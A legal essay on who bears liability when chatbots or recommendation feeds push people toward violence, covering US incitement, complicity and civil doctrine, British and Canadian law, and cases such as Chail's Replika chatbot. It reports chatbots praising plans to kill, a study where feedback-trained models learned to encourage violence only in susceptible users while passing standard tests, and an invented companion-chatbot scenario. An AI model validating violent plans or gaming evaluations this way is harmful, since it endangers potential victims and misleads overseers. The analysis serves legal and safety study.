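# Legal responsibility when an AI system drives people to violence and no one intended it

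## How harm can arise without intent, and what the law means by intent

When someone commits a violent act, anyone who urged them on, helped them prepare or carelessly let a known danger continue may also be prosecuted or sued. Many of the rules for such cases depend on *mens rea*, the mental state that a crime requires of the accused. For the most serious crimes, that state is usually some form of intent.

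Software can now contribute to violence. A recommendation feed can show an angry man one inflammatory post after another, and a chatbot can agree with him that his neighbour deserves a beating, while the company that runs it wants only longer visits and happier customers. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, a legal study of AI and intent, point to a growing number of settings in which no individual human plausibly intended the precise act that has legal consequences. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that if liability depends on intention, the use of AI programs might escape it. How far that warning holds depends on why such software behaves as it does and on what lawyers mean by intent, which is broader than wanting something to happen.

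### How training can favour a harmful reply

An optimizing system is software that adjusts itself to raise a measured score, such as time spent or user ratings. The score is called the system's objective.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its chatbot, ChatGPT. Engineers begin with a base model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. They train it further on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, an automated form of trial and error. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely. Some signals track whether an answer is correct or safe, and others track whether users like it.

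Suppose a user writes that his neighbour has humiliated him and ought to suffer. Some possible replies would calm him down and others would take his side. If people in his mood rate the replies that take their side more highly, or keep talking for longer after them, those replies score better and the next update makes them more common. The engineers choose the score, the training conversations and how strongly to optimise for the score, and those choices produce the behaviour without anyone writing a rule that calls for it. The software doesn't need to plan the behaviour either. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, describe a common class of reinforcement-learning system that has no model of the world and learns only by trial and error, though they argue that even such a system can have a kind of intent.

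The mathematics is simple enough to follow. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between pairs of answers and a second model learns from their choices to assign rewards. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the user is wrong. In their idealized version of training, the new probability of a reply $y$ is proportional to its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward $r(y)$:

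$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\beta$ measures the optimization pressure, which amplifies any bias already in the score. In an invented example, a base model sides with the angry user in 10% of its replies, and each of those replies scores one point higher than any reply that does not. At $\beta = 1$ the share rises to about 23%, and at $\beta = 3$ to about 69%. If siding with the user scored one point lower instead, $\beta = 3$ would reduce the share to about 0.5%.

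A lean toward agreeing with the user is common. Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score answers that agreed with a user's mistaken belief and answers that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Generating more candidate answers and keeping the highest-scoring one raised the rate of agreement on those prompts and lowered it on the rest. The researchers suggest that raters may favour a reply that feels supportive, or may share the user's mistake. The prompts were factual questions, so the study does not show whether the result extends to grievances.

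Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a model that had already gone through safety training and optimized it for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, some of these users expressed a strong desire to commit violence, steal or take drugs, and rewarded the model for supporting them. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them. Even when only 2% of the simulated users gave such rewards, the model learned to identify them from cues about their character, while still behaving properly with the vast majority. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change. Because the researchers designed the gullible users themselves, the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward encouragement to violence. But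 it shows that a company could produce this behaviour without asking for it, and that ordinary tests could miss it.

Training on approval is only part of the cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from base models to finished releases, on multiple-choice questions. Every base model was swayed to some degree when the prompt contained someone's claim about the answer. Base models largely did not drop an answer because the user objected, but every version with later training did. A company may therefore inherit the first tendency from the text its model learned from and add the second through its own tuning.

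Something similar happened in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By OpenAI's account, the updated model validated doubts, urged impulsive actions and ended up "fueling anger" in ways the company had not intended. Several changes that had each looked beneficial had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Trials with a small group of users went well, and the company released the update, then began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI had every reason to stress in its account that it meant no harm, but it also admitted that it had given good user results more weight than its testers' concerns.

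### Feeds and chatbots

A feed ranks material that other people have made. The software estimates how likely the user is to click, watch or comment on each post, puts the posts with the highest estimates at the top, and updates its estimates based on what the user then does. If furious videos hold attention, the software ranks them higher. Williams and colleagues note that companies can train feeds and chatbots with the same methods and under similar commercial incentives.

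Feeds and chatbots differ in who composes the words. Every inflammatory post in a feed has a human author, who may well have intended its effect. A chatbot can use the neighbour's name, the history of the quarrel and last night's conversation to produce an endorsement of violence that no human wrote. This difference matters under Section 230, the 1996 US statute that bars treating an online service as the publisher of content others provide.

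Feeds and chatbots also collect different information. A feed mostly records behaviour, such as how long someone watched, while a chatbot may receive a user's plan for violence in plain language, including the victim's name. But storing a message on a server does not mean that any employee knows about it, and the law has extensive rules on what counts as knowledge.

### Four levels of fault, and oblique intent

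The usual American starting point for defining intent is the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its drafters wanted legislatures to stop using words like "maliciously" and "wickedly". Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that these words had no fixed meaning. The Code has legal force only in states that enact it, often with changes. New Jersey's *General requirements of culpability* (2022) follows its wording closely.

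The Code has four levels of fault, and driving offers an example of each. A person acts with purpose when causing the result is his "conscious object". In *Borden v. United States* (2021), a Supreme Court case about sentencing, Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a man who drives straight at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him. A person acts with knowledge when he is aware that the result is practically certain to follow. Kagan's example was a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going, knowing he will run the pedestrian over even though he would prefer a clear road.

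Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A commuter who is late for work sees the light turn red, realizes that someone may be stepping off the kerb, and drives through anyway. Negligence involves the same sort of risk, but the person fails to notice it when he should have, like a driver too absorbed in choosing a song to see the light change. Both require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would act, so an ordinary lapse is not criminal negligence under the Code. The reason for taking the risk also matters, because the risk must be unjustifiable. An ambulance driver who runs the same red light to reach a patient may be as aware of the danger as the commuter and still not be reckless.

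Under the Code, proof of a higher level always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If a statute names no mental state, the prosecution must show at least recklessness. If the statute says "intentionally", the prosecution must show purpose, so the getaway driver's knowledge would not be enough.

English law draws that last line elsewhere. Under its doctrine of oblique intent, a virtually certain result counts as intended if the accused foresaw it, even if he did not want it. In *Regina v. Moloney* (1985), Lord Bridge gave the example of a man who boards a plane that he knows is going to Manchester. The man intends to travel to Manchester, even if it is the last place he wants to be.

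The leading case is the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). A father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, and the child died. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jurors that they could find intent if the father had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder. The House of Lords replaced the conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn held that the "substantial risk" test blurs the line between intention and recklessness, and that to find intent, the jury had to find that the father foresaw serious injury as a virtual certainty.

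The test is demanding, as Lord Steyn acknowledged. A terrorist who plants a bomb may not meet it when the explosion kills a member of the bomb disposal team, because he did not foresee that death as virtually certain. He could still be charged with manslaughter, which can carry a life sentence.

Different legal systems give the same state of mind different names. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* describes an activist who blows up a factory that uses child labour, practically certain that the night guard will die, though she would prefer not to hurt him. Under the Model Penal Code she kills the guard knowingly, while an English jury could find that she intended to kill him. Examples like this involve one act and the few people it endangers. A company with millions of users may be nearly sure that its product will harm someone, but have no idea whom.

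Courts almost never have direct evidence of a mental state. The trial judge in *Moloney* reminded the jury that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see what he had intended, and had to judge by what he did, what he said and the circumstances. After a 1961 decision, English law conclusively presumed that people intend the natural and probable consequences of their acts, but Parliament ended that presumption in 1967. Juries now decide from all the evidence what the accused actually intended or foresaw. In a case against a company, that evidence would probably consist of emails, test reports and minutes of meetings.

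### Criminal and civil liability

The state brings a criminal case in order to punish. In the United States, the prosecution must prove every element of the crime, including the mental state, beyond a reasonable doubt. English judges tell jurors that they must be sure of guilt, but in *Are you sure?*, McKeown, Keane and Stares report survey evidence of a serious risk that jurors take "sure" to mean absolutely certain.

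In a civil case, the injured person, or the family of someone who has died, usually sues for compensation. The claimant normally has to show only that the alleged facts are more likely than not to be true. American lawyers call this standard a preponderance of the evidence, and English, Canadian and Australian lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. One killing can lead to both a criminal and a civil case, and a defendant who is acquitted can still lose the civil case.

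The mental element is also often easier to prove in a civil case. Ayres and Balkin point out that, for intentional wrongs, American civil law treats a person who knows that a consequence is substantially certain as if he had desired it, which comes close to the English idea of oblique intent. Much civil litigation requires no intent at all. In an ordinary negligence claim, the court asks whether the defendant took the care that a reasonable person would have taken, whatever he was thinking, and the claimant need not show the gross deviation that the Model Penal Code requires. Civil law also imposes strict liability in some cases, which is liability for harm without proof of intent or carelessness. The Code mostly confines strict liability to minor offences and to other statutes whose wording plainly imposes it.

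### The companion chatbot example

This case and its figures are invented. An American firm runs a companion chatbot, which 40 million people talk to for company and advice. The firm tunes it on user ratings and session length.

Each year, 2,000 users say during long conversations that they want to hurt a person they name. The chatbot discourages them or changes the subject in 1,400 of these cases and endorses the idea in the other 600. An available fix is a second program that recognizes a threat against a named person and switches the chatbot to replies that discourage violence and suggest a break. It would cost $6 million a year, or 15 cents per user, and cut the endorsements from 600 to 60, at about $11,000 for each one prevented.

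A tester reviewing past conversations finds the pattern and reports it, with these figures, to the manager in charge of the next version. The manager is the most senior person to read the report, and ships the new version without the fix because the fix shortens sessions.

Some months later, an adult user starts complaining to the chatbot about his neighbour, whom he already hates. Over several weeks, he says that he wants to kill the man. The chatbot calls his anger justified and his plan brave, but does not supply a weapon, method or date. No employee reads the conversation. The user then kills the neighbour.

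| Person | What they knew | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers | Ratings and session length made up the objective. They had not seen the endorsements of violence. | A chatbot that people liked and used for longer. |
| The tester | The chatbot endorsed violence in about 600 conversations a year, and the fix would prevent most of them. The tester did not know of this user or his neighbour. | The fix in place before the release. |
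| The manager | Everything in the report, and the effect of the fix on session length. The manager did not know of this user or his neighbour, or how many of the 600 would attack anyone. | Longer sessions. The manager did not want anyone to come to harm. |
| The user | He was about to kill a particular man. | His neighbour's death. |

The company has never tried to find out how many of the 600 users go on to attack the person they named. The fix would have stopped nine endorsements in ten, but nobody can say whether it would have stopped the one this user received, or whether he would have killed his neighbour anyway.

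## Criminal incitement and solicitation

If a friend rather than a chatbot had spent those weeks telling the user in the companion chatbot example that his plan to kill his neighbour was brave, a prosecutor would probably consider two crimes, incitement and solicitation. Incitement means urging others toward lawless action, and solicitation means asking or encouraging someone to commit a particular crime. In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech places especially tight limits on prosecuting incitement.

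### Directed, imminent and likely

The governing test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television reporter to a rally on an Ohio farm. The reporter filmed hooded figures, some armed, around a burning cross, and Brandenburg warning that "there might have to be some revengeance taken" if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 statute against advocating violence as a means of political reform, and he faced one to ten years in prison.

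The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating violence only if the words are directed to producing imminent lawless action and are likely to produce it. "Directed to" refers to what the speaker is trying to bring about, "imminent" to how soon it would happen, and "likely" to how probable it is in the circumstances. The prosecution must prove all three. It is therefore not incitement to hope for a riot next year, or to call for one now in front of a crowd that will obviously ignore the speaker.

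Many incitement cases fail on imminence alone, and the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973) shows how short the delay can be. A sheriff and his deputies were clearing 100 to 150 antiwar demonstrators from a street, and an agitated crowd stood at the kerb facing the police, when Gregory Hess said loudly that they would take the street "later", or perhaps "again". The Indiana courts found that he had meant to incite the crowd and was likely to succeed. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Hess had at worst advocated illegal action "at some indefinite future time" and had not addressed any particular person or group. Three justices dissented because "later" could have meant within minutes and the trial court was free to read it that way.

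### What the speaker must intend

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the speaker's state of mind in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. In some he pictured her death, and each time she blocked him, he opened a new account. Colorado convicted him by proving that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. It did not have to prove that he knew this.

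The Court set that judgment aside. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, accepted that a threat frightens its victim whatever the sender understands. But people who fear misjudging where the line falls will also hold back lawful speech, and requiring proof of a guilty mind reduces this effect. For threats, the majority required recklessness about whether others would take the words as threatening violence. Requiring purpose or knowledge would have let more wrongdoers escape liability while adding little protection for legitimate speech. The Court had also long used recklessness as the standard for defamation of public figures.

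Incitement requires a more culpable state of mind. Kagan wrote that the Court's earlier decisions had demanded specific intent, "presumably equivalent to purpose or knowledge". She explained that incitement is often "a hair's-breadth away" from political protest, and that in the early twentieth century the Court had let governments jail people for mere advocacy. She acknowledged that a "clueless speaker" can cause the same harm as a deliberate one. The First Amendment still protects that speaker, in civil suits as well as prosecutions.

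One open question is whether incitement requires purpose or only knowledge. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, describes it as requiring purpose. On that reading, a firm that only wants users to have longer sessions can never be guilty of incitement. If knowledge is enough, a prosecutor can at least ask what the firm knew.

### Applying the test to the companion chatbot

Imminence and likelihood depend on the words and their setting, so they don't change with whether the company, the manager or the tester stands trial. The chatbot named no date, and its praise for a plan discussed over several weeks is much like the advocacy of action at an "indefinite future time" in *Hess*. The prosecution would have a better argument for imminence if the chatbot had called the user brave after he wrote that he was leaving the house with a weapon. Likelihood is easier to argue because the user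 already hated the neighbour and kept saying that he wanted to kill him, although the company has never counted how many such conversations end in an attack.

Intent is the larger obstacle, because neither the tester nor the manager wanted violence. The manager knew that the chatbot would endorse violence about 600 times a year, but knowing that it will produce those words is different from being practically certain that someone will act on them.

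The manager also did not know what the chatbot had told this user. Everyone in *Counterman* agreed that a person who delivers a sealed envelope without knowing it contains a threat is not liable for that threat. But Kagan's envelope example does not cover a postmaster who has learned that 600 of next year's envelopes will contain threats, but not which ones, and the manager's position is closer to that postmaster's.

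Better data could strengthen the case on knowledge. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each endorsement independently had a 1% chance of leading to an attack. The chance of at least one attack in a year would be

$$1 - 0.99^{600} \approx 99.8\%$$

A manager who had that figure would be practically certain that somebody would come to harm. But the chance of violence in any single conversation would be only 1%, and the *Brandenburg* test applies to particular speech in particular circumstances. The prosecutor would have to add up the conversations to prove knowledge, and would then need evidence specific to this conversation to show that violence was likely. If the chance per endorsement were 0.1%, the yearly figure would fall to about 45%, and the argument for knowledge would fail too.

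The company is no easier to convict than its employees, unless the law can combine what several people separately knew into a corporate state of mind. The chatbot itself cannot be a defendant. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) argues that speech the First Amendment does not protect is also unprotected when AI produces it, so a court could order that the speech stop. He thinks that punishing the people behind the system is much harder if they did not know it would produce such speech. Incitement complicates this, because the speaker's intent is part of what makes incitement unprotected.

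### Private encouragement and solicitation

Brandenburg spoke at a rally and Hess spoke in a crowd, but the companion chatbot talked privately with one man about one victim and adapted to his answers for weeks. That seems closer to what most people mean by egging someone on than anything Hess said. *Brandenburg* offers some support for this view, since the Court contrasted the abstract teaching of violence with "preparing a group for violent action and steeling it to such action". Kagan's explanation in *Counterman* that the strict intent rule exists to protect political dissent also supports it, because praise for a plan to murder a neighbour has little to do with politics.

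Some writers would relax the test for online speech. In *The Brandenburg Test and Online Radicalism*, Stojceski points out that radicalization tends to happen gradually, so there may be no single post just before the violence. Stojceski quotes Anna Rhoads's 2022 proposal for a sliding scale for speech that social media algorithms promote. If violence was extremely likely, recklessness would be enough and the violence could be less imminent. The manager might well count as reckless for weighing a reported danger to life against session length. But the prosecution would still have to prove that violence was extremely likely, and the company has no figures that would show this.

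The comparison with private encouragement therefore considerably weakens the case for requiring imminence, but it does not identify a person who intended the encouragement, as the crime of solicitation requires. Solicitation has no imminence requirement. Someone who asks an acquaintance to kill her husband next spring commits the crime at once, even if the acquaintance refuses. Under the Model Penal Code, the solicitor must command, encourage or request another person to commit a specific crime, with the purpose of promoting or facilitating it. If a friend had called the user's plan brave, hoping that he would carry it out, a jury could convict the friend.

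The requirement of purpose matters because the crime can be complete before anyone acts on the words, which are often the only conduct. Purpose distinguishes someone soliciting a shooting, who wants it to happen, from a man who mutters that somebody ought to shoot his landlord. Under the Code, even near-certain knowledge that the crime will follow is not enough. In the companion chatbot example, only the user wants the neighbour dead, so the tester, the manager and the company all fall outside the offence.

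### R v Chail

English courts have dealt with a case of this general kind. On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had created a companion called Sarai on Replika, a chatbot app. LBC's *Star Wars fanatic with AI girlfriend given nine-year sentence* quotes messages shared in court. Chail wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and the chatbot replied, "That's very wise." When he asked whether he would be able to do it, it answered, "Yes, you will."

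In *Rex and Jaswant Singh Chail*, the sentencing judge, Hilliard (2023), described a more mixed record. The chatbot told Chail on 11 December that his purpose was to live, but on 22 December it reassured him about going after his target earlier than planned. Chail told police he gave himself up because he remembered being told that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

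One psychiatrist thought that Chail, lonely and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Another, whom the prosecution had instructed, thought it might have reinforced his intentions. But Chail had conceived the plan early in 2021 and bought the crossbow in November, before he opened the app. The case is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can turn someone toward violence, but better evidence that one can encourage a person who has already decided on it, and that the same software may also help to stop him.

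Chail pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. Hilliard found that Chail had become psychotic by the day of the offences, but that his responsibility was "still significant" because the idea of killing the Queen came before the illness. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital, and five more on licence. Chail was the only defendant, and Hilliard assigned no responsibility to the company behind Replika in his remarks.

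### Lower fault requirements in Britain and Canada

A prosecutor might have been able to do more against a chatbot company under British law. Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to publish a statement that is likely to encourage members of the public to commit terrorism. The offence is much broader than American incitement in fault and timing, because recklessness about that effect is enough and no attack has to be imminent.

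The encouragement offence still does not cover the companion chatbot. Hall (2025), writing as the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, calls chatbot radicalization the most difficult legal problem that generative AI raises in his field. He describes a private conversation between a user and a chatbot as a "closed loop". Nobody publishes anything to another human being, so the offence does not apply, however inflammatory the exchange. The people who trained the chatbot do not appear to be publishers either, and they do not know exactly what it will generate. The companion chatbot example also falls outside the offence because killing a neighbour out of personal hatred is not terrorism, which requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

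The Serious Crime Act 2007 applies to crime in general, including murder. Section 44 covers people who intend to encourage or assist an offence. Section 45 does not require that intent. A person can be guilty under it if he does something capable of encouraging or assisting an offence, believing that the offence will be committed and that his act will encourage or assist it. Recklessness is enough for some of the Act's secondary elements, but this central belief is closer to knowledge. The manager believed at most that some users might attack someone, not that they would.

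The Act can also treat the manager's inaction as an act if it was a failure to discharge a duty. Hall considers whether AI developers have such a duty. English law requires someone who accidentally starts a fire with a cigarette to do something about it, and a programmer who knows that his system is producing terrorist content has arguably created a danger in the same way. Hall finds this argument highly doubtful because no court has applied the duty to a tool for producing speech, such as a word processor. That comparison suits a companion chatbot less well, because the chatbot composed the praise for the killing itself instead of recording what its user typed.

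Hall is also wary of inferring intent from the number of users. The developer of a general model with millions of users may be virtually certain that some of them will generate terrorist content with it. Under the English doctrine of oblique intent, the developer would then intend that result, and the same reasoning would apply to the maker of a word processor. Hall therefore prefers an offence limited to software specifically designed to stir up hatred. This offence would not cover a firm that designed its chatbot to win good ratings.

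Hall seems to have come to see new laws as less urgent. In January 2024 he called for them after posing as an ordinary user on the website character.ai and talking to its chatbots, according to LBC's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots* (2024). By July 2025 he saw little evidence that an existing problem required them, though he thought acting early might have some benefit, since isolated people and children could be especially vulnerable.

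Canadian law comes closer to covering the manager. *R v Hamilton* (2005) concerned a man who had sold computer files by email, including bomb-making instructions and a program for generating credit card numbers. The trial judge acquitted him of counselling crimes that nobody went on to commit, partly because he had only wanted to make money. A majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the judge had confused motive with intent, and ordered a new trial on the charge of counselling fraud. The majority defined counselling as deliberately encouraging or actively inducing a crime. It held that the accused must either intend the crime to happen or be aware of an unjustified risk that the counselling is likely to lead to it.

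On that definition, the firm's wish for longer sessions would be no defence. But a Canadian prosecutor would still have to prove that the manager, who knew about the endorsements, knew that an attack was likely, not just possible. The prosecutor would also have to show that the manager did the encouraging. Hamilton chose to send his emails and knew what they advertised, whereas the manager released a program that later wrote its own replies to a stranger. A court would have to extend *Hamilton* considerably to treat those replies as the manager's deliberate encouragement.

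## Aiding and abetting, and using an innocent agent

A person who helps or encourages a killer can be guilty of the murder itself through complicity, also called aiding and abetting. This is a graver charge than incitement, but it has no imminence requirement, so the weeks of conversation in the companion chatbot example would not rule it out. The prosecution has to prove that the person helped or encouraged the crime and intended it.

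### An act of help and an intention

Justice Kagan set out the federal rule in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). Three people drove to a park to sell a pound of marijuana. A buyer punched one of them and ran off with the drugs, and one of the sellers got out and opened fire. Witnesses disagreed about where each seller had been sitting, so it was unclear which one had the gun. Prosecutors argued that one of the sellers, Justus Rosemond, was guilty of using a gun in a drug deal even if someone else had fired it, because he had taken part in the deal.

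The Court held that an accomplice must take some affirmative step to further the crime and must intend to facilitate it. The first requirement is easy to meet. Encouraging words can be enough, the amount of help is irrelevant, and help with one part of a crime counts as help with the whole. The requirement is just as easy to meet in English law. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) cites the Court of Appeal case *R v Giannetto* for the rule that a man who hears of a plan to kill his wife and answers "oh goody" has encouraged her murder. An accomplice can be guilty even if the killer would have gone ahead alone, as the user in the companion chatbot example might have done.

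Intention is harder to prove. Kagan relied on Judge Learned Hand's formula that an accomplice takes part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about", but she did not think this required enthusiasm. A getaway driver who wanted to rob a shop, but goes along when the others choose a bank, intends to help rob the bank, whether he drives with "a happy heart or a sense of foreboding". An accomplice who takes part with full knowledge of the plan has the required intention, provided he learned of it early enough to walk away. The trial judge had not explained this timing requirement to Rosemond's jury, so the Court set the judgment aside.

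The company in the companion chatbot example is more like a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how he will use the weapon, than a getaway driver, who has joined the robbers. A prosecutor might still try to present the company's manager, who did not want anyone to be hurt, as a reluctant driver. Kagan mentioned the gun-shop owner in a footnote but declined to say whether he would be an accomplice. He is not one under the *Model Penal Code*, which requires the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime. In England, the Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* (2016) that an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage, and that foreseeing the crime is only evidence of that intent.

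### Businesses with criminal customers

*Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (Sheppard, 2026) finds a likely defence for AI developers in a California case, *People v. Lauria* (1967). Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes who used it to take calls from clients. He gave them no special treatment. The court held that knowingly serving them was not a crime unless he intended to further their business or at least had a stake in it.

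Sheppard, a criminal defence specialist, thinks that developers with no stake in their users' crimes could raise the same defence, even if occasional tragedies are foreseeable. The defence may be weaker when the crime is a killing, because the *Lauria* court also suggested that a jury could infer intent solely from a supplier's knowledge of a serious crime. But Lauria knew which of his customers were breaking the law, and a developer with millions of users usually does not.

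Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, compares two federal prosecutions that show what kind of evidence can establish intent rather than just knowledge. Managers at Backpage, a classified advertising website, edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers to get past the site's own moderators. Two officers pleaded guilty and three more were found guilty at trial. FedEx, according to its indictment, kept delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial. *Artificial Guilt?* attributes the different results to how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals and how far the company had shaped its business around them.

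The companion chatbot company looks like FedEx in most of these respects. Only 2,000 of its 40 million users threaten a named person in a year, and the company did nothing to attract them. The chatbot did give detailed help, since it spent weeks discussing one man's plan to kill one victim. But detail matters in such cases because it shows what the helper wanted, and no employee was watching when the software wrote its praise for the killing. At Backpage, by contrast, people edited the ads.

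Federal prosecutors seem unlikely to pursue this theory. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse of them. He was speaking about digital assets, and his policy does not bind state prosecutors.

### *Taamneh* and civil liability

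Victims can also sue for aiding and abetting, and the leading case concerned recommendation algorithms. In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that makes anyone who knowingly provides substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism liable. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that their algorithms helped it do so. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim.

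Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that the Court took its test from a 1983 case, *Halberstam v. Welch*, in which a woman kept the books for her partner's burglary business and he killed a man during a break-in. She had not known about the killing, but the court made her pay compensation because violence was a foreseeable result of the crimes she was knowingly helping with. Civil law can therefore hold people responsible for a death they did not want or know about, but only if they knowingly and substantially helped with some wrongdoing. The Supreme Court held that the social media companies had not given such help.

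Justice Clarence Thomas compared the platforms to mobile phone networks, which do not aid a drug deal just because the dealers use them to arrange it. He described the recommendation algorithms as part of the platforms' infrastructure and "agnostic" about content, because they matched any material with any user likely to want it. In *The Internet Survives SCOTUS Review (This Time)*, Goldman reads the opinion as requiring something like a custom arrangement between the platform and the wrongdoer, which claimants will rarely be able to prove.

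"Agnostic" describes what the companies wanted better than what their software did. Training software on an objective such as viewing time can steer violent material toward the people who watch it longest, even though the objective contains no preference for violence. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* criticizes the Court for treating such systems as passive. That description suits a companion chatbot even less, because the chatbot composed its praise for one user and one plan, while a phone network only carries a caller's words. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately in *Taamneh* to stress that the decision rested on the particular allegations before the Court, so a later court could treat a chatbot's help as more substantial. The claimant would still have to prove that the company knowingly gave that help.

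Two later rulings have made that harder. Mexico sued American gun manufacturers, alleging that they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. A federal statute shields gun makers from most such suits, but not if they aided and abetted illegal sales. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico's allegations did not amount to aiding and abetting. Kagan wrote that a company does not aid and abet crime merely because it knows that some people misuse its products, even if it could take measures to reduce the misuse. The manager's decision about the $6 million fix comes close to fitting that description. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers assisted. The neighbour's family would have the advantage of being able to point to a particular killing, but the manager knew nothing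 about it beforehand.

*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) concerned an internet provider that did have information about particular customers. Cox had received more than 160,000 notices about accounts used to share music illegally, and it had kept serving most of those customers. The Supreme Court held that this did not make Cox liable for their copyright infringement. Cox would be liable only if it intended its service to be used to infringe, and the record companies could prove that intent only by showing that Cox had induced infringement or tailored its service to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but objected that the majority had needlessly closed off other routes to liability, including aiding and abetting.

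*Cox* is a copyright case and does not govern claims about a killing. But if courts extended its reasoning, the company might not be liable for aiding and abetting even if an employee had read the user's threats and left his account open. The family's best reply would be that calling a plan brave is inducement, and that an internet provider does nothing similar when it carries a customer's data. They would then have to show that someone at the company meant to induce the killing.

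### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded at least five others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner, who was a student there, is charged with murder and attempted murder. He has pleaded not guilty, according to Gold (2026), in *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI*. His trial has moved to June 2027, as Chaney (2026) reports in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*.

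A year after the shooting, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. He said Ikner had consulted ChatGPT before the attack and that it had given him advice about weapons, timing and location. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports Uthmeier as saying his prosecutors had told him that if a person had been giving the answers, "we would be charging them with murder". OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime, had given factual answers that were widely available from public sources, and had not encouraged anything illegal. The company also said it had contacted the police after the shooting to share information about the suspect's account.

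The legal basis is Florida's law of principals. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime that someone then commits or attempts may be a principal to it, and is just as responsible as the perpetrator. This summary omits the mental state required by Florida's standard jury instruction on principals, which is a conscious intent that the criminal act be done.

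The investigators appear to be looking for a person with a guilty mind. They demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats from March 2024 onward, its organizational charts for three dates and a list of the employees who worked on ChatGPT. Uthmeier said they would examine "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and that people should answer for it if they knew such events might happen and still put profit first. Complicity in murder requires intent, but knowing that something might happen is at most recklessness, and failing to do what one should have done is negligence.

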